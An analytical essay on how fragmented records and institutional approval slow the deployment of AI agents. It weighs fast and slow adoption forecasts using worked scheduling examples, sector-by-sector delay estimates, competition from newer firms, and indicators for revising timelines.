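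### What has happened by late 2026?

AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. A doctor can type a case into a chatbot without the hospital connecting any of its systems, so these figures are evidence about how fast people take up AI, but not about how easily an agent can use an institution's records.

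The fast view fits software engineering best, where agents already do much of the work. But even there, good records don't remove the other steps of the job. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding, executing and delivering, and say AI compresses only the executing. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes the essay, says AI also helps him decide and verify, though he still has to understand the problem deeply himself.

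In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler argues that the drop-in worker has arrived. He is 85% sure that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that a company installs and then treats like a knowledge worker, meets his definition of artificial general intelligence. He notes that the advance came from integration rather than a new model. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who have long said that AI companies need to build products as well as models.

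Financial results look more like the slow forecast. Gordon (2026) reports in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results. The article, which features Ming Lu of the investment firm KKR, attributes the gap to organisational structure. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of Apollo, another investment firm, who sees no payoff outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth. A J-curve would also produce low measured productivity while firms reorganise, so low productivity now doesn't rule out large gains later or show that fragmented data is the cause. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports that executives said most companies have bought access to AI tools without working out what to do next.

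Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was too high, but not wildly. He expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a check that Claude largely carried out, put the best figure at $60 billion in March. But revenue can grow without integration, since a firm can buy thousands of chatbot subscriptions and not connect any of them to its accounts.

Readers' comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, illustrate how uneven the change has been. A technical lead at a software company wrote that the job had become almost unrecognisable in 18 months. A state agency employee replied that nothing had changed in that time and the agency might go backwards because its IT department couldn't keep its software updated.

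So far, the fast view has been more accurate about work that one person or team can hand to an agent, and the slow view about work that depends on several departments or institutions. Neither view can be fully tested yet, because Aschenbrenner's date is 2027 and Alexander's gap starts only once AI can do 90% of knowledge work jobs.

### A model of one deployment

A simple example with illustrative numbers can show how much of a delay comes from the data. Suppose a council wants an agent to update pension and housing records after a death. It needs eight months to get approval for access, nine to integrate the systems, four to test the agent and three to change how staff work. A much better AI model then cuts the integration time by 90%, from nine months to 0.9.

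| How the council schedules the work | Original total | Total after the cut | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after another | 8 + 9 + 4 + 3 = 24 months | 8 + 0.9 + 4 + 3 = 15.9 months | 8.1 months |
| Approval and integration side by side | 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 months | 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 months | 1 month |

When approval and integration run side by side, testing can't start until both are finished. Integration initially takes a month longer than approval, so shortening it by more than a month doesn't make testing start any sooner, because the lawyers are still working on approval. Better data tools therefore reduce the delay only while integration is the slower of the two.

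The same is true of approval. Cutting approval time by 90% and leaving integration alone would save the council 7.2 months if the stages ran in sequence and nothing if they ran side by side. Cutting both would reduce the side-by-side total by 8.1 months, to 7.9. Improvements can be valuable in combination even when each looks almost worthless by itself, so a pilot that tests only one may be misleading.

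The council would probably fall between the two schedules. Engineers can build a connection using invented records while they wait for approval, but they may discover only later that the pension fund's real records contain three kinds of membership number.

Uncertainty makes faster integration more useful. Suppose approval is equally likely to take four or 12 months and integration five or 13, independently. The averages are still eight and nine, but the slower of the two takes 10.75 months on average, because either one can run late. With the two running side by side, the total averages 17.75 months. Cutting integration time by 90% reduces the total to 15 months, saving 2.75 months instead of the one month calculated from averages alone. A forecaster who uses only average durations will underestimate both the delay and the benefit of faster integration.

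The answer also depends on what counts as fragmentation. The council needs the pension fund's approval because a different body holds the records. If fragmentation means only mismatched formats and missing connections, it delays the council by one month in the side-by-side case. If it also includes divided ownership, it could account for much of the 8.1 months that the council saves by speeding up both stages.

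### How the delay varies between organisations

The ranges below are rough judgements for a first agent that can change important records. They assume that approval and integration happen at the same time. Each total combines either all the low ends of the ranges or all the high ends.

| Months | Approval | Integration | Testing | Process change | Total | Total with integration cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
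| New firm | 0–1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 2–5 | 1–4 |
| Large company | 2–6 | 6–15 | 2–5 | 3–9 | 11–29 | 7–20 |
| Hospital | 4–9 | 3–12 | 4–9 | 2–6 | 10–27 | 10–24 |
| Government department | 9–24 | 6–18 | 4–9 | 4–12 | 17–45 | 17–45 |

A new firm's founders can approve access in an afternoon. The firm probably runs a few modern cloud services with APIs, and its staff have no old procedures to give up. It might still have to wait for a bank or supplier.

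Better integration saves the large company the most time, between four and nine months. It owns most of the records, so its managers can settle access internally, but it may have dozens of old systems and a software supplier that restricts outside agents. The range fits MIT NANDA's finding that large companies took at least nine months. Process change is slow because several departments have to agree on who does what.

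Nearly all hospitals in the United States have software with a standard API for reading records, so integration can take as little as three months. Writing to the record may require the software supplier's help. Testing takes longer than in most companies because a mistake can injure someone. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Epic's sepsis tool seemed accurate in internal tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Better connections between hospitals wouldn't have fixed the tool, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

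A government department may need a new legal basis, a published notice or another body's agreement before it can start. It also has to find the money and staff. Faster integration doesn't shorten the delays in the table because approval takes longer than integration at both ends of the range.

But a department could have quick approval and very poor systems. If approval took nine months and integration 18, the 90% cut would save nine months. A hospital with four months of approval and 12 of integration would save eight. A forecaster should therefore ask about the organisation before using its sector's average.

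On these assumptions, a forecast should allow about one month for poorly connected records at a new firm, four to nine months at a large company, and up to three months at a typical hospital. At a typical government department, poorly connected records add little to the wait for approval. These figures cover only the delay before an agent starts work, not the cases it can never handle because nobody recorded the necessary facts.

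Organisations also don't all start on the same day. If equal numbers decide to deploy an agent in each of the next ten years, half will have decided after five. If deployment then takes 24 months, half will have a working agent after seven years. Cutting integration time by 90% only reduces that to about 6.3 years, even if the stages run one after another. In this example, the time organisations take to decide delays adoption far more than the time they spend on data.

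### Could new organisations replace the slow ones?

Fragmented data would matter less if customers moved to organisations that never had the problem. A new online insurer can design its records for agents from the start, and if it takes an old insurer's customers, nobody has to repair the old insurer's databases. AI Futures Project makes the related argument that laggards matter less than the most aggressive adopters.

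Some signs of this have appeared in software. The Batch's *Meta Pivots From Open Weights, Big Pharma Bets on AI* (2026) says that teams built around AI build products much faster and that some of their engineers now do a wider range of jobs. According to Latent Space, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still expected a one-person company worth a billion dollars to emerge in 2026. Such a company would show how much one person can do with agents, but it wouldn't necessarily have taken customers from an older company.

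Newcomers also take time to replace established companies. If newcomers have 1% of a market and double their share every year, they will have 4% after two years and pass half during the sixth. An established company that needs 24 months to install an agent would lose few customers in that time. Newcomers matter more where established companies never fix their records, or take so long that the newcomers' share doubles several times.

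Competition works best where customers can leave easily and take their data with them, as with online shops, bookkeepers and software companies. Open banking makes it easier for a new financial company to start with a customer's real transactions. Business customers move more slowly because, as one of Alexander's readers pointed out, contracts last for years and switching suppliers is risky.

Health care gives new companies less room to avoid fragmented data by starting their own records. A telehealth company can take over repeat prescriptions or simple consultations and keep tidy records of them. It can't easily replace an emergency department, which needs a building, licences, specialist staff and contracts with insurers. The company also needs its patients' histories, so it inherits some of the fragmented data from the hospitals it competes with.

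Taxpayers can't switch to a rival tax office, and the register of deaths, the courts and most state benefits have no competitors either. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Private companies can build agents that deal with such bodies, for example to prepare tax returns, but the bodies still hold the official records. A government could set up a new agency with new systems, though it would have to move the old records or keep both systems running.

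Jobs that involve several institutions also depend on the slowest one. Suppose the Jackson family's paperwork involves tax, pension, housing and benefits bodies, each with a 70% chance of accepting changes from agents within three years. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four will accept them by then is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The fastest adopters may therefore be a good guide to AI's effect on competitive markets but a poor guide to when a bereaved family can leave everything to an agent.

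### Which indicators should change the estimate?

In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful. A forecaster should therefore track deployment outcomes as well as model scores. It helps to have an indicator for each stage of a project, because an improvement at one stage may not shorten the whole project.

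| Indicator | Would shorten the estimate | Would lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of live agents that can change a system of record | A rise in purchasing, billing or benefits | More agents, but nearly all of them only read or draft |
| Time from signed contract to first live case | A fall at large companies and hospitals | No change, although models improve |
| Supplier's engineering hours per installation | A steady fall | Each new customer still needs a custom project |
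| Time to approve access | Standard agreements that several bodies accept | More lawsuits or stricter terms for APIs |
| Market share of firms built around agents | Repeated doubling outside software | Newcomers stay small or inherit the old records |

Write access is probably the most informative of these. Surveys such as Fivetran's don't separate agents that summarise invoices from agents that pay them. A better survey would, and it would also record what share of an agent's changes go through without a person approving each one. That share could rise because the agent has become reliable or because a manager has become careless, so the survey should collect error rates too.

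The time from contract to live use is easy to misreport. Suppose six of ten projects go live after an average of eight months and the other four are still waiting after 20. A supplier could truthfully report an average of eight months for completed projects, but that leaves out the four still waiting. The share of all projects live after 12 months would be a fairer measure.

This indicator can also help settle the forecasters' disagreement. If models keep improving and deployment times fall sharply while approval rules stay the same, integration was probably the main cause of delay, as the fast view suggests. If deployment times barely change, the main cause was probably something else. Researchers would need to compare similar projects, because companies may start with the easy ones and move on to harder ones.

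Engineering hours measure integration more directly. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as a sign that AI companies now accept the need for this work. If agents can install themselves, suppliers should need fewer engineers per customer, though the total number of engineers could still rise if the number of customers grows faster.

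Access alone is a poor indicator. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a "thinking" model on any given day, almost a year after these models were added. Benchmark scores are also limited. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* notes that researchers still test AI on neatly defined tasks because those are the easiest to grade. A higher score is a good reason to expect shorter integration, but it is almost no help in estimating how long a pension fund's legal review will take.
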